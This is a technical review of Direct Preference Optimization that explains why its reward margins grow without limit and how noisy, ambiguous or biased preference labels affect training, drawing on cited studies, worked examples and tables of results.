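# Unbounded reward margins in DPO, and whether stopping at a fixed improvement helps with noisy preference data

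## How DPO learns from preference pairs, and how the labels go wrong

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of fitting a model to such judgements. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. "Preferred" and "dispreferred" refer to how the responses were labelled, which may be wrong.

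DPO trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair more strongly than it did at the start. The loss, the number that training reduces, keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, however large the gap becomes. When a pair is mislabelled, this teaches the model to favour the worse response. One proposed remedy is to stop widening the gap once a pair has reached a fixed improvement over the starting model. Whether that helps depends on how the loss works and on what is wrong with the labels.

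### From a preference to a loss

RLHF takes two stages. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives a score r(x, y) to response y for prompt x. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that score well. The scores are trustworthy only for text like that on which the reward model learned, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from it:

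maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how large the penalty is for that movement.

Learning scores from choices requires a rule that connects the two, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

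DPO exploits that last fact. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is why nobody uses the formula directly. But it can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model:

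r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one response's reward from the other's. The resulting preference probability involves only the language model and its reference, which let Rafailov and colleagues drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels. The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] takes the reward model's place and is usually called the implicit reward.

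Write y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the dispreferred one. The log-ratio difference h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of y_w over y_l:

h = log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The reward margin is m = βh, and the loss for the pair is −log σ(m).

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the dispreferred one −40, so it favours the dispreferred response by 2 nats (units of natural logarithm). Partway through training, the values are −41 and −44, so the model now favours the preferred response by 3 nats. Then h = 3 − (−2) = 5, which means training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one by about 148. With β = 0.1, the margin is still only 0.5, which corresponds to 62% confidence in the label, since σ(0.5) is 0.62. The loss is 0.47, down from log 2 = 0.69, its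 starting value for every pair. With β = 0.5, the same change gives a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08.

Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with a weight proportional to σ(−m). In the example the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.38. If the label were reversed at this point, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.97 and the weight 0.62. DPO thus gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate, so the weighting is useful, at least where the labels are right.

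### Errors, ambiguity and shared bias

The simplest labeling error is marking the worse response as preferred. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-examined part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of dialogues labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness. In one dialogue, the user likes the idea of board games for a date and asks for other activities. The preferred response keeps discussing board games, while the rejected one suggests dancing, hiking and cooking together. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model such mistakes as random flips, where each correct label is reversed with the same probability q, called the flip rate.

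Other pairs have no correct label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, give the example of a user who wants an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. People will disagree about which is better, and neither side is mistaken. Im and Li use a second model for this situation, in which the probability of the label is σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true difference in reward and ω measures uncertainty. At ω = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, so under DPO's own assumptions, some labels will favour the lower-reward response. Increasing ω moves the probability of every label closer to 1/2.

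Random flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, whereas ambiguity mostly affects close ones. Real disagreement looks more like ambiguity. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared human votes with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two language models being compared widened.

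Yeh and colleagues also looked at why their own annotators disagreed. They attributed 28% of the low-agreement samples to subjective questions, 29% to annotators applying different criteria and 37% to annotators setting different thresholds for the same criterion. That leaves little room for plain mistakes, but low-agreement samples would contain few of those anyway, because people re-checking an obviously wrong label will agree with one another. The original labels were also unreliable when both responses were harmful or both were useless, because the labellers had no "both are bad" option and had to pick one more or less arbitrarily.

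Bias is a different problem from random flips because many labels share it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers tend to look more helpful, and fluent wrong answers tend to win over correct ones. AI judges, which now supply the labels for many datasets, have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list, adding no information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. Random flips tend to cancel as pairs accumulate, but a model trained on more labels that favour length learns that bias better. Detecting such bias takes other tools. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how individual preference labels affect a reward model's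 performance and uses the estimates to find labeller biases.

Labelling errors and ambiguity would be easier to tell apart if datasets recorded several votes on each pair, but most record only one. Suppose ten people split seven to three. Averaged over their ten labels, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite margin that reflects the split, m = log(7/3), or about 0.85. If the dataset keeps only one of the ten labels, chosen at random, opinion looks unanimous, and three times in ten it looks unanimous for the response most people rejected. Even many votes would not fully separate errors from ambiguity. If 70% of people prefer a response and a fifth of all labels then flip at random, 62% of the recorded votes favour it (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), the same as in an error-free 62–38 split.

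Asking the same person again does not always resolve doubt about a label, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that individual annotators gave to similar prompts in two datasets. The median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the comparable pairs in PRISM and on about a third in PluriHarms. When judgements are this unstable, it is hard to say what the correct label is, and so whether the recorded one is wrong.

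### How much noise the datasets contain

Papers on robust versions of DPO usually open with a noise rate. Im and Li cite more than 25% for HH-RLHF, and Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite 20 to 40% across various settings. Both figures are based on measurements, but most of those measurements are not counts of errors.

The 25% figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on the HH-RLHF labels, shuffling the order of the data each time, and averaged the ten margins for every training pair. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on labels that favoured the other one. No person judged those labels to be wrong. The procedure could miss errors that the models had memorised, and it could flag correct labels on unusual pairs as errors.

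Still, Wang and colleagues have good evidence that many of these labels are wrong. Reward models trained only on the lowest-ranked fifth of the data did worse than chance on held-out pairs, and reversing the labels in that fifth improved them. GPT-4's labels for the validation set matched only 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the most negative margins. Near a margin of zero they matched 54.4%, about as expected for ambiguous pairs. The 25% therefore includes both likely errors and near-ties that happened to fall below zero.

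Two other relabelling efforts produced similar figures. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) released a cleaned version of HH-RLHF in which 20,938 of the 72,652 remaining training pairs, or 29%, are marked "Opposite", apparently because their labels were reversed. *RLTHF* (2025) found that a model's ranking contradicted the label for 25% of pairs in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Reversing those labels before DPO training raised the win rate against a supervised baseline from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, so the reversals probably corrected more labels in that dataset than they made wrong. On TL;DR the win rate rose from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is too small a gain to show much.

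Liang and colleagues support the range of 20 to 40% with seven citations. One is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), and the other six are the sources for that paper's table of noise rates. Only one of the table's ten entries concerns human labellers. Five give the mismatch between AI judges and people, and four give the mismatch between reward models and people.

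The human entry, 19 to 37%, matches the disagreement rates in Zheng and colleagues, whose labellers agreed with one another on 81% of first-turn comparisons when ties were left out and on 63% when ties counted. The study measured disagreement among 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues class as experts, although Gao and colleagues describe the figures as noisy labels from crowd workers. The relevant figure for DPO is 19%, because the upper figure also includes cases in which one person declared a tie and another did not, which cannot happen in DPO data, where every pair has a winner.

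The rate at which labellers disagree is higher than the flip rate, even if every disagreement is somebody's mistake. Two labellers who each err independently with probability q will disagree on 2q(1 − q) of pairs, so 19% disagreement corresponds to a flip rate of about 11%. Wang and colleagues quote 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. On the same assumption, that 37% disagreement corresponds to a flip rate of about 25%. If some of the disagreement is difference of opinion, the true error rates are lower still.

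Some published estimates are much higher or lower. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% for the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but 3.6% for HelpSteer and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF. The two high figures cannot be rates of random flipping. If labels flip at random with probability q, no judge can match them more than 1 − q of the time. In Gao and colleagues' table, AI judges disagree with as few as 27.9% of the labels on Anthropic's data, and a reward model disagrees with 26.3% on the Stanford set, so random flips must be rarer than that. The same limit applies to labels that go against the majority view of an ambiguous pair, and to the two problems combined. It does not apply to shared bias, because a judge that also favors longer responses can match labels biased toward length.

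For HH-RLHF, then, a quarter is a reasonable upper estimate of errors and minority opinions combined, and the share of outright errors is probably smaller. Existing errors also affect experiments, because researchers who flip labels on purpose usually start with data of unknown quality. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps up to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from ratings, and otherwise takes the labels as they are. If a quarter of a dataset's labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and the condition marked 0% would really have 25% wrong labels. Im and Li avoided HH-RLHF for this reason and tested on Anthropic's model-evaluation datasets, which they regard as a cleaner baseline.

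## Why DPO sets no limit on the reward margin

The DPO loss, −log σ(m), approaches zero as the reward margin m grows but never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss. In a real training run, how large the margin gets depends on how quickly it grows and on whether anything besides the loss limits it.

### How fast the margin grows

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), so training pushes each pair's margin up with strength σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the weight DPO puts on that pair. The push starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, but it is positive at every finite margin.

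The simplest case is a single pair whose margin training can adjust directly. Suppose the steps are so small that the margin moves continuously, an idealisation called gradient flow, and that its speed equals the push:

dm/dt = 1/(1 + e^m)

Rearranging gives (1 + e^m) dm = dt, and integrating from m = 0 at time 0 gives:

m + e^m − 1 = t

Once m is large, the exponential term dominates and m is close to log t. The margin has no upper limit, but each further unit of margin multiplies the total time by about 2.7.

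| Margin m | Confidence in the label, σ(m) | Push, σ(−m) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 8 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 58 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 2,988 |

Raising the margin from 4 to 8 takes about 50 times as long as raising it from 0 to 4, and it increases the model's confidence in the label by less than two percentage points. But at β = 0.1, those four units of margin add 40 nats to the log-ratio difference, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the dispreferred one by more than 10^17.

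Training a language model changes its weights, which determine m. If g is the length of the gradient of h with respect to the weights, which measures how far h moves for a small change in them, the chain rule gives dm/dt = β²g²σ(−m). With a constant g, the margin would follow the same curve with time rescaled. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that g was not constant. A rough estimate of g, averaged over each batch of pairs, rose from about 260 to 360 during the first epoch (one pass through the data) of one run, and from about 240 to 370 in another. Because the growth rate depends on g², the margin at a given m was growing about twice as fast by the end of that epoch as at the start.

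Margins grow roughly logarithmically under plain gradient descent, but they can grow faster in practice because most DPO training uses Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers divide each update by a running average of the recent gradient size. If the gradient shrinks on every pair at once, the division largely cancels the shrinkage.

### Certain preferences and single labels

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reached the same conclusion by working out where DPO training would end if it ran to completion. If everyone prefers y to y′, the probability of choosing y is 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model that probability is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which is below 1 for every finite gap in reward, so the gap would have to be infinite.

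The best model for a given reward reweights the reference model by exp(r/β), so the odds of the losing response are:

π*(y′)/π*(y) = [π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y)] · exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]/β)

As the reward gap goes to infinity, the right-hand side goes to zero for any value of β (which Azar and colleagues write as τ). The optimal model therefore never produces y′, even if β is very large and the reference model produced y′ half the time. The KL penalty is still part of the objective, but it is finite here, so an unbounded reward outweighs it. If the reference model gives each of two responses probability 1/2, moving all the probability to one of them adds a penalty of only β log 2.

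Few real preferences are certain, but a dataset with one label per pair makes them look certain. If 80% of people prefer y, a single label still gives an estimated preference of 100% for the response chosen. Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy for such data gives the other response zero probability, for any β. When the label comes from the minority, the response that most people prefer gets zero probability. A few more labels don't reliably fix this, because three independent labels will all agree 52% of the time, and ten will all agree 11% of the time.

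To check the theory, Azar and colleagues trained a toy model that had only three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. The training data had one label for each pair: *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *a* over *c*. They ran 18,000 steps of Adam at several values of β, repeating each setting ten times. In every run, DPO put all its probability on *a*. If the last label had been *c* over *a*, the three labels would have formed a cycle, and the loss would have had a finite minimum with all three responses scored equally.

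More generally, when each response has its own adjustable score, a finite optimum exists only if no group of responses wins all of its comparisons with responses outside the group. In the first dataset, a is such a group by itself. In a typical DPO dataset, most responses appear in a single pair, so nearly every preferred response is also such a group. Azar and colleagues point out that when there are many possible responses and few labels, many responses will never win a comparison, and DPO drives their probability to zero on very little evidence. They argue that the model should stay close to the reference in such cases, because the data provide so little information about how good those responses are.

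### Why a separate reward model is less exposed

RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same logistic loss, so the ideal reward gap for one-sided labels is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because real reward models underfit. Developers regularise them, which keeps the learned reward gap finite.

The second stage of RLHF takes that reward as given and weighs it against the KL penalty. If the reward model's gap for a pair is 3 and β is 1, the best model multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e³, or about 20. Raising β to 3 reduces the factor to e, or about 2.7. In both cases, running reinforcement learning for longer brings the model closer to that factor but not past it. The penalty can limit the change in the odds because the reward gap was fixed before this stage began.

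DPO has no such intermediate stage. The language model's log-probabilities define the reward, so the reward gap keeps growing as long as the model trains.

This explanation depends on how people train reward models in practice, and Azar and colleagues did not test it by comparing DPO and RLHF on a language model. They did prove that the two methods have the same optimal model whenever the Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimum, even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The methods differ only when the minimum lies at infinity, and then the outcome depends on what stops each stage of training.

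### Divided labels give a finite optimum

The seven-to-three vote described earlier had a finite optimum, and so does any other divided vote. If a share p of the labels favours y, the average loss for the pair is:

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p. The labels for y push the margin up, those against push it down, and the two balance when the model's confidence equals the share of labels, σ(m) = p. The optimum is therefore:

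m = log(p/(1 − p))

The optimal margin is log 4, or about 1.39, for p = 0.8. It rises to 2.20 for p = 0.9 and 4.60 for p = 0.99. Training for longer doesn't change this optimum, and exceeding it raises the loss.

Here, as in the RLHF objective, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The optimal log-ratio difference is h = log(p/(1 − p))/β, so for an 80–20 split it is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.8 nats at β = 0.5.

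In DPO, a pair's optimal margin is finite only when its recorded labels disagree. If ten labels all agree, the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows. A method that gives every pair a finite optimal margin has to build that limit into its loss. IPO does this with a fixed target, and the vote-based method VPO uses targets that depend on vote counts.

### What an unlimited margin allows

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, extended the argument from one pair to a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set the probability of each response separately. Each pair's margin can then vary independently, and the loss on each pair is lowest when its margin is infinite. Every optimum of the DPO loss therefore has an infinite margin on every training pair, for any positive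 β. In their account, β can only slow the approach to this optimum.

The margin can be infinite even when the preferred responses are very unlikely. The loss depends on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so the margin grows without limit if the dispreferred response's probability goes to zero while the preferred response's stays above zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that any model meeting those two conditions is an optimum, including models that assign almost all probability to text that appears nowhere in the training data and almost none to the preferred responses.

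In the earlier example, the preferred and dispreferred responses started with log-probabilities of −42 and −40. If training lowers them to −60 and −200, h is 142 nats. With β = 0.1, the margin is then 14.2 and the loss is less than one millionth, even though the preferred response has become about 66 million times less likely.

Such optima can exist without training ever approaching them, so Fisch and colleagues worked through a case in which gradient descent does move towards them. They used a bag-of-words model, which gives each word its own weight and ignores word order. Suppose the preferred response is "the soup was very good" and the dispreferred one is "the soup was very bad". The four shared words cancel, so each update raises the weight of "good" and lowers the weight of "bad". At first this makes the preferred response more likely. But once "good" makes up more than about a fifth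 of the model's output, further increases reduce the probability of "the", "soup", "was" and "very" so much that the preferred response becomes less likely with each step. The margin rises throughout training, and the model ends up favouring "good good good good good".

The damage happens fastest when the two responses are similar, because they then differ by only a few words. Fisch and colleagues conclude that stopping training early enough to protect similar pairs leaves the model undertrained on pairs that differ more. A real language model takes account of word order and context, so the example shows how the damage can happen, not what a real model is likely to output. However, Fisch and colleagues cite earlier work in which preferred responses lost probability during DPO training of real models.

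The most important assumption is that the model can set each pair's margin separately. Fisch and colleagues defend it by noting that language models have billions of parameters, far more than there are training pairs, and that most pairs have only one label or a few. A model could therefore fit every pair separately, but it may take a long time to do so. Until the network learns to tell similar pairs apart, it has to give them the same margin. If 80% of the labels on a group of such pairs agree, the shared margin will settle near log 4, as it would for a single pair whose labels were split 80 to 20. The margins will start to grow again when the network learns features that separate the pairs. How long that takes has to be measured, and it determines how much protection a large dataset gives when each pair has only one label.

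Fisch and colleagues also show two ways to create a finite optimum. The first is to add a penalty for giving low probability to responses that the reference model produces. In a simplified version computed on the training responses, the penalty's gradient is constant while the DPO loss's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and the two balance at m = log(α − 1), where a larger α means a weaker penalty. With α = 10, the margin stops at 2.2. The second, which they call distillation, is to train the language model until its margins match the reward gaps of a separate reward model. Since any trained reward model gives finite scores, the target margins are finite too. Distillation thus restores the protection that Azar and colleagues attribute to RLHF, without reinforcement learning.

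### Where real runs stop

Nobody trains a language model for an infinite time, and in practice margins often level off. Kruzhilov offers a simple account of where. The slope of the loss with respect to h has size βσ(−βh). Assume that updates to a pair become negligible once this falls below some tolerance δ. The shrinking sigmoid brings the slope down, while random fluctuations between batches, a decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps determine how small a slope is too small to matter. Solving βσ(−βh) = δ gives the stopping point:

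h = (1/β) · log(β/δ − 1)

β appears in two places because it has two effects. A larger β makes the initial push on h stronger, but it also makes the push fade at a smaller h. If β is less than 2δ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the model hardly moves. Above that, h rises to a peak at about β = 4.6δ and then declines. This conflicts with the usual reading of β, under which a smaller value always lets the model move further from the reference.

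Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Alibaba's four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 preference data for up to six epochs, at 14 values of β. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which lacks Adam's rescaling, with the same learning rate throughout. The table shows some of the results on held-out pairs. Each run's results come from the epoch where the model ranked those pairs best, by a measure that does not depend on β. The margin and push columns are calculated from the mean h.

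| β | Mean h (nats) | Margin m = βh | Push at that margin | KL from reference, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16.2 | 0.008 | 0.50 | 0.042 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 29.4 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 14.9 | 2.98 | 0.05 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 12.3 | 3.69 | 0.02 | 0.010 |

As β increases, the log-ratio difference rises and then falls, as predicted, but the reward margin rises throughout the table. Whether a larger β makes DPO more or less aggressive therefore depends on which quantity one measures.

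The table also shows that the sigmoid cannot explain every plateau. At β = 0.0025, where the model moved furthest, the push at the mean margin was still 0.41, down from 0.5 at the start. Even for a pair at the 95th percentile, with h = 708, the margin was only 1.8 and the push 0.15. The learning rate and the length of the run must have been the main limits there. At β = 0.3, the push had fallen to a twentieth of its starting value, so the shape of the loss mattered much more. Margins on the training pairs may have been larger.

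The theory matches the shape of the data well but matches its scale less closely. Kruzhilov estimated δ at 0.00060 from the position of the peak and 0.00064 from the whole curve, but both estimates come from the same runs. The predicted values of h also had to be multiplied by about 0.35 to match the observed means. More importantly for the question of a limit, δ is a single fitted number that combines fluctuations, learning-rate decay and the finite length of training, and the fit cannot show how much each contributes. These factors probably affect the margin differently. Random fluctuations can hide a small push, but a push that always points the same way still adds up over many steps. The margin does stop growing when the learning rate decays to zero or the run ends, but where it stops depends on the developer's chosen schedule.

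In longer runs on other data, the plateau varied. On UltraFeedback with β = 0.01, the KL divergence per token seemed to level off, rising from 0.48 after one epoch to 0.80 after five and 0.81 after six. A run on HH-RLHF with a different model and β = 0.005 did not level off. Its divergence was 2.3 after one epoch, 3.1 after five and 4.1 after six, and the last epoch brought the largest increase since the first. The loss on held-out pairs was lowest after two epochs, at 0.634, and rose to 0.661 by the end. This was one run at a high learning rate, and KL divergence is not the margin, but the model clearly kept changing after it had stopped improving on held-out pairs.

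### What β does in practice

The effect of β on training speed is easy to see with SGD. In the HelpSteer3 runs, the size of the first gradients was proportional to β to within about 2%. Adam's rescaling removes most of this effect. Kruzhilov calculates that the rescaling fails to do so only when β is extremely small, below about 10⁻⁵ at the start of training for one model and below 10⁻⁶ for another. Developers usually choose values between 0.01 and 0.2, where Adam removes nearly all of the effect.

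With Adam at ordinary settings, the region where the model hardly moves disappears, and training stalls at roughly the same margin m whatever β is. Since h = m/β, doubling β halves how far the model moves on each pair. The usual advice that a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference therefore holds in this range. But when each pair has one label, β has this effect by changing where an unfinished run stops. A longer run or a higher learning rate would move the model further at the same β.

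The loss is a poor measure of how far the model has moved from the reference, because it depends on β and h only through their product. A pair with h = 100 at β = 0.01 has the same loss as one with h = 50 at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov showed this in training on UltraFeedback by halving the learning rate when doubling β. From the first epoch on, the two settings' held-out losses differed by no more than about 0.005, but the KL divergence from the reference was three to four times as large at β = 0.01.

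The extra movement also made the model worse on this dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model that had moved further had a length-corrected win rate of 48.6%, against 62.4% for the model that had stayed closer. These are averages over four runs of each, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. A developer watching only the loss would have had no reason to prefer either model.

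## What wrong labels do to a model as training goes on

The DPO loss keeps pushing a pair's margin up even when the label is wrong. The argument for stopping at a fixed improvement holds only if this extra pushing also makes wrong labels more harmful, which depends on whether the model learns each pair separately or learns something the pairs have in common.

### How hard the flipped pairs push

Suppose 100 training pairs all express the same preference, such as correct answers over incorrect ones, but 20 of them have flipped labels. Suppose also that the model has learned the true pattern and favours the better response in every pair by a margin of 3. On a clean pair, the margin measured against the label is 3, so the pair's gradient has weight σ(−3) = 0.047. On a flipped pair, that margin is −3, so the weight is σ(3) = 0.953. The weights add up to 3.8 for the 80 clean pairs and 19.1 for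 the 20 flipped pairs, so the flipped pairs supply 83% of the total.

Liang and colleagues see a danger that this weighting amplifies the wrong labels. But the flipped pairs push in the opposite direction to the clean ones. If all 100 pairs share one margin, the two groups partly cancel:

| Margin for the better response | Push per clean pair | Push per flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of total push | Net push towards the better response |
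|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | +30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% | +6.9 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 83% | −15.3 |

At a margin of 3, the flipped pairs are pulling the shared margin back down. Plain DPO starting from zero would not normally get that far, because the net gradient reaches zero at 1.39. It could do so if its steps were large enough to overshoot, or if it had trained on clean pairs earlier in the same run. The 83% figure is therefore correct at a margin of 3, but it doesn't show that noise gets worse as training continues.

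### Two extremes

When all pairs share one margin and 20% of the labels are flipped, the flipped labels act like minority votes, and the margin settles at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 however long training runs. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the same optimum for labels that conflict because some are wrong.

Random flips also leave the ranking intact in this case if the flip rate is below one half, but they make the model less sure of the better response. Liang and colleagues show that if a share P of people prefer a response and labels flip at rate q, the optimal model's preference probability becomes P + (1 − 2P)q. For P = 90% and q = 20%, that is 74%, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

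Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran simulations close to this extreme. They fitted a linear model with 10 or 50 features, far too few to memorise individual pairs, to 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons. The relative error in DPO's fitted weights rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.56 with 20% random flips and 0.87 with 40%. Much of that error was in the scale of the weights. The direction of the weights determines how the model ranks responses. With the symmetric features in this test, random flips don't bias that direction, but they make it less precise. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, it was off by about 22 degrees, compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the correct labels.

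Errors that follow a pattern do more damage. Luo and colleagues also concentrated the flips on pairs with a high value of an irrelevant feature, as a biased annotator might. When the features had a skewed distribution, the direction DPO learned was off by 16 degrees at a 10% flip rate and 58 degrees at 40%. The model learned the annotator's bias along with the true preference, and contradictions between labels protected it much less.

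At the other extreme, the model can set each pair's margin separately. The margins of the 80 clean pairs and the 20 flipped pairs then grow along the same curve without limit, so the model becomes as confident in the wrong labels as in the correct ones. The flipped pairs supply 20% of the push throughout, because the model fits their labels as well as it fits the clean ones. The model would learn nothing about new pairs, so a held-out test would show neither harm nor benefit.

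### Between the extremes

A real language model does both kinds of learning, and a small extension of the example shows how they interact. Give every margin two parts: a shared part s, which favours the better response in all 100 pairs, and a part that belongs to one pair alone. Measured against the labels, the margin is s + a on a clean pair and b − s on a flipped pair, where a and b are the pairs' own parts. If all the parts are equally easy to move, gradient flow gives:

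ds/dt = 80σ(−(s + a)) − 20σ(−(b − s))

da/dt = σ(−(s + a))

db/dt = σ(−(b − s))

All 100 pairs move the shared part s, while only one pair moves each separate part a or b. So s passes 1 by about time 0.07 and soon levels off near 1.39, before the separate parts have changed much. After that, a flipped pair's separate part grows about four times as fast as a clean pair's, because the push on it is 0.8 rather than 0.2. By about time 2.4, the flipped pairs' separate parts have cancelled the shared part, and the model starts to rank those pairs as labelled. By about time 90, their margin has reached 4, which corresponds to 98% confidence in each wrong label.

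As the model fits the flipped pairs, their effect on the shared part s weakens, so s starts to rise again from 1.39 and reaches about 3.5 by time 90.

A new pair's margin has no part specific to that pair, so it equals s, and the model still ranks the pair correctly. The higher margin is justified if the 20 disagreeing labels were accidents, because the pattern then holds in every pair. But if those labels recorded a minority view, the model is now 97% confident when it should be 80% confident.

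The example leaves out how fitting one pair changes the model's behaviour on similar prompts, which is the most likely source of harm. A model that memorises a wrong label on a question about drug doses may give worse answers to other questions about doses. How far such errors spread depends on the network, and no calculation on a single shared margin can predict it.

Dataset size and the number of passes affect which kind of learning dominates. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100, the shared part would pass 1 in a hundredth as many passes, but memorising a flipped pair would take about as many as before, because the pair's own part moves only when training reaches that pair. Memorisation therefore plays a larger role in many passes over a small dataset than in one pass over a large one. A higher learning rate speeds up memorisation. Training fewer weights limits it, as in low-rank adaptation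 (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A model can easily fit an error in a pair with distinctive wording, but it has trouble fitting opposite labels on two nearly identical pairs.

Research on other kinds of network gives some support for the order of learning in the example. *ChronoSelect* (2025), which proposes a method for training on noisy labels, reviews earlier findings that deep networks can memorise a whole dataset of random labels but tend to learn simple patterns from the clean examples first and fit the wrong labels later. Many methods for noisy data therefore treat examples with a persistently low loss as probably correct.

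Networks don't always fit the right labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic problems with some wrong answers, and in the early epochs the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones. The paper's explanation is that wrong labels can receive a larger training signal per example, which is also why b outpaces a in the example above. Larger networks memorised faster. These experiments computed each update from the whole dataset, whereas DPO training uses small batches. An arithmetic rule may also be harder to learn than a preference for, say, more relevant answers, in which case the pattern shared by the right answers would do less to slow the fitting of wrong ones.

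### How performance falls as noise rises

Gao and colleagues ran the study most often cited on DPO's sensitivity to noise. They trained T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to continue dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model, trained on human preferences, served as the "gold" reward model. For each prompt, the smaller model wrote eight responses, which they randomly grouped into four pairs. The gold model's scores determined the correct label for each pair, so the flip rate was known exactly, apart from any flaws in the gold model.

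They then corrupted the labels in three ways: flipping them at random, making flips more likely on close pairs, and adding random errors to the scores before choosing a winner. The noise rate went up to 50%, with β at 0.5 and five to ten repeats. They also used the gold model to evaluate the results, comparing the trained model's answers with those of the model before DPO.

Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise the win rate was still above 50%, so DPO was doing some good. The win rate dropped below 50% only when the labels were completely random. At the same noise rate, the three types of noise did similar damage.

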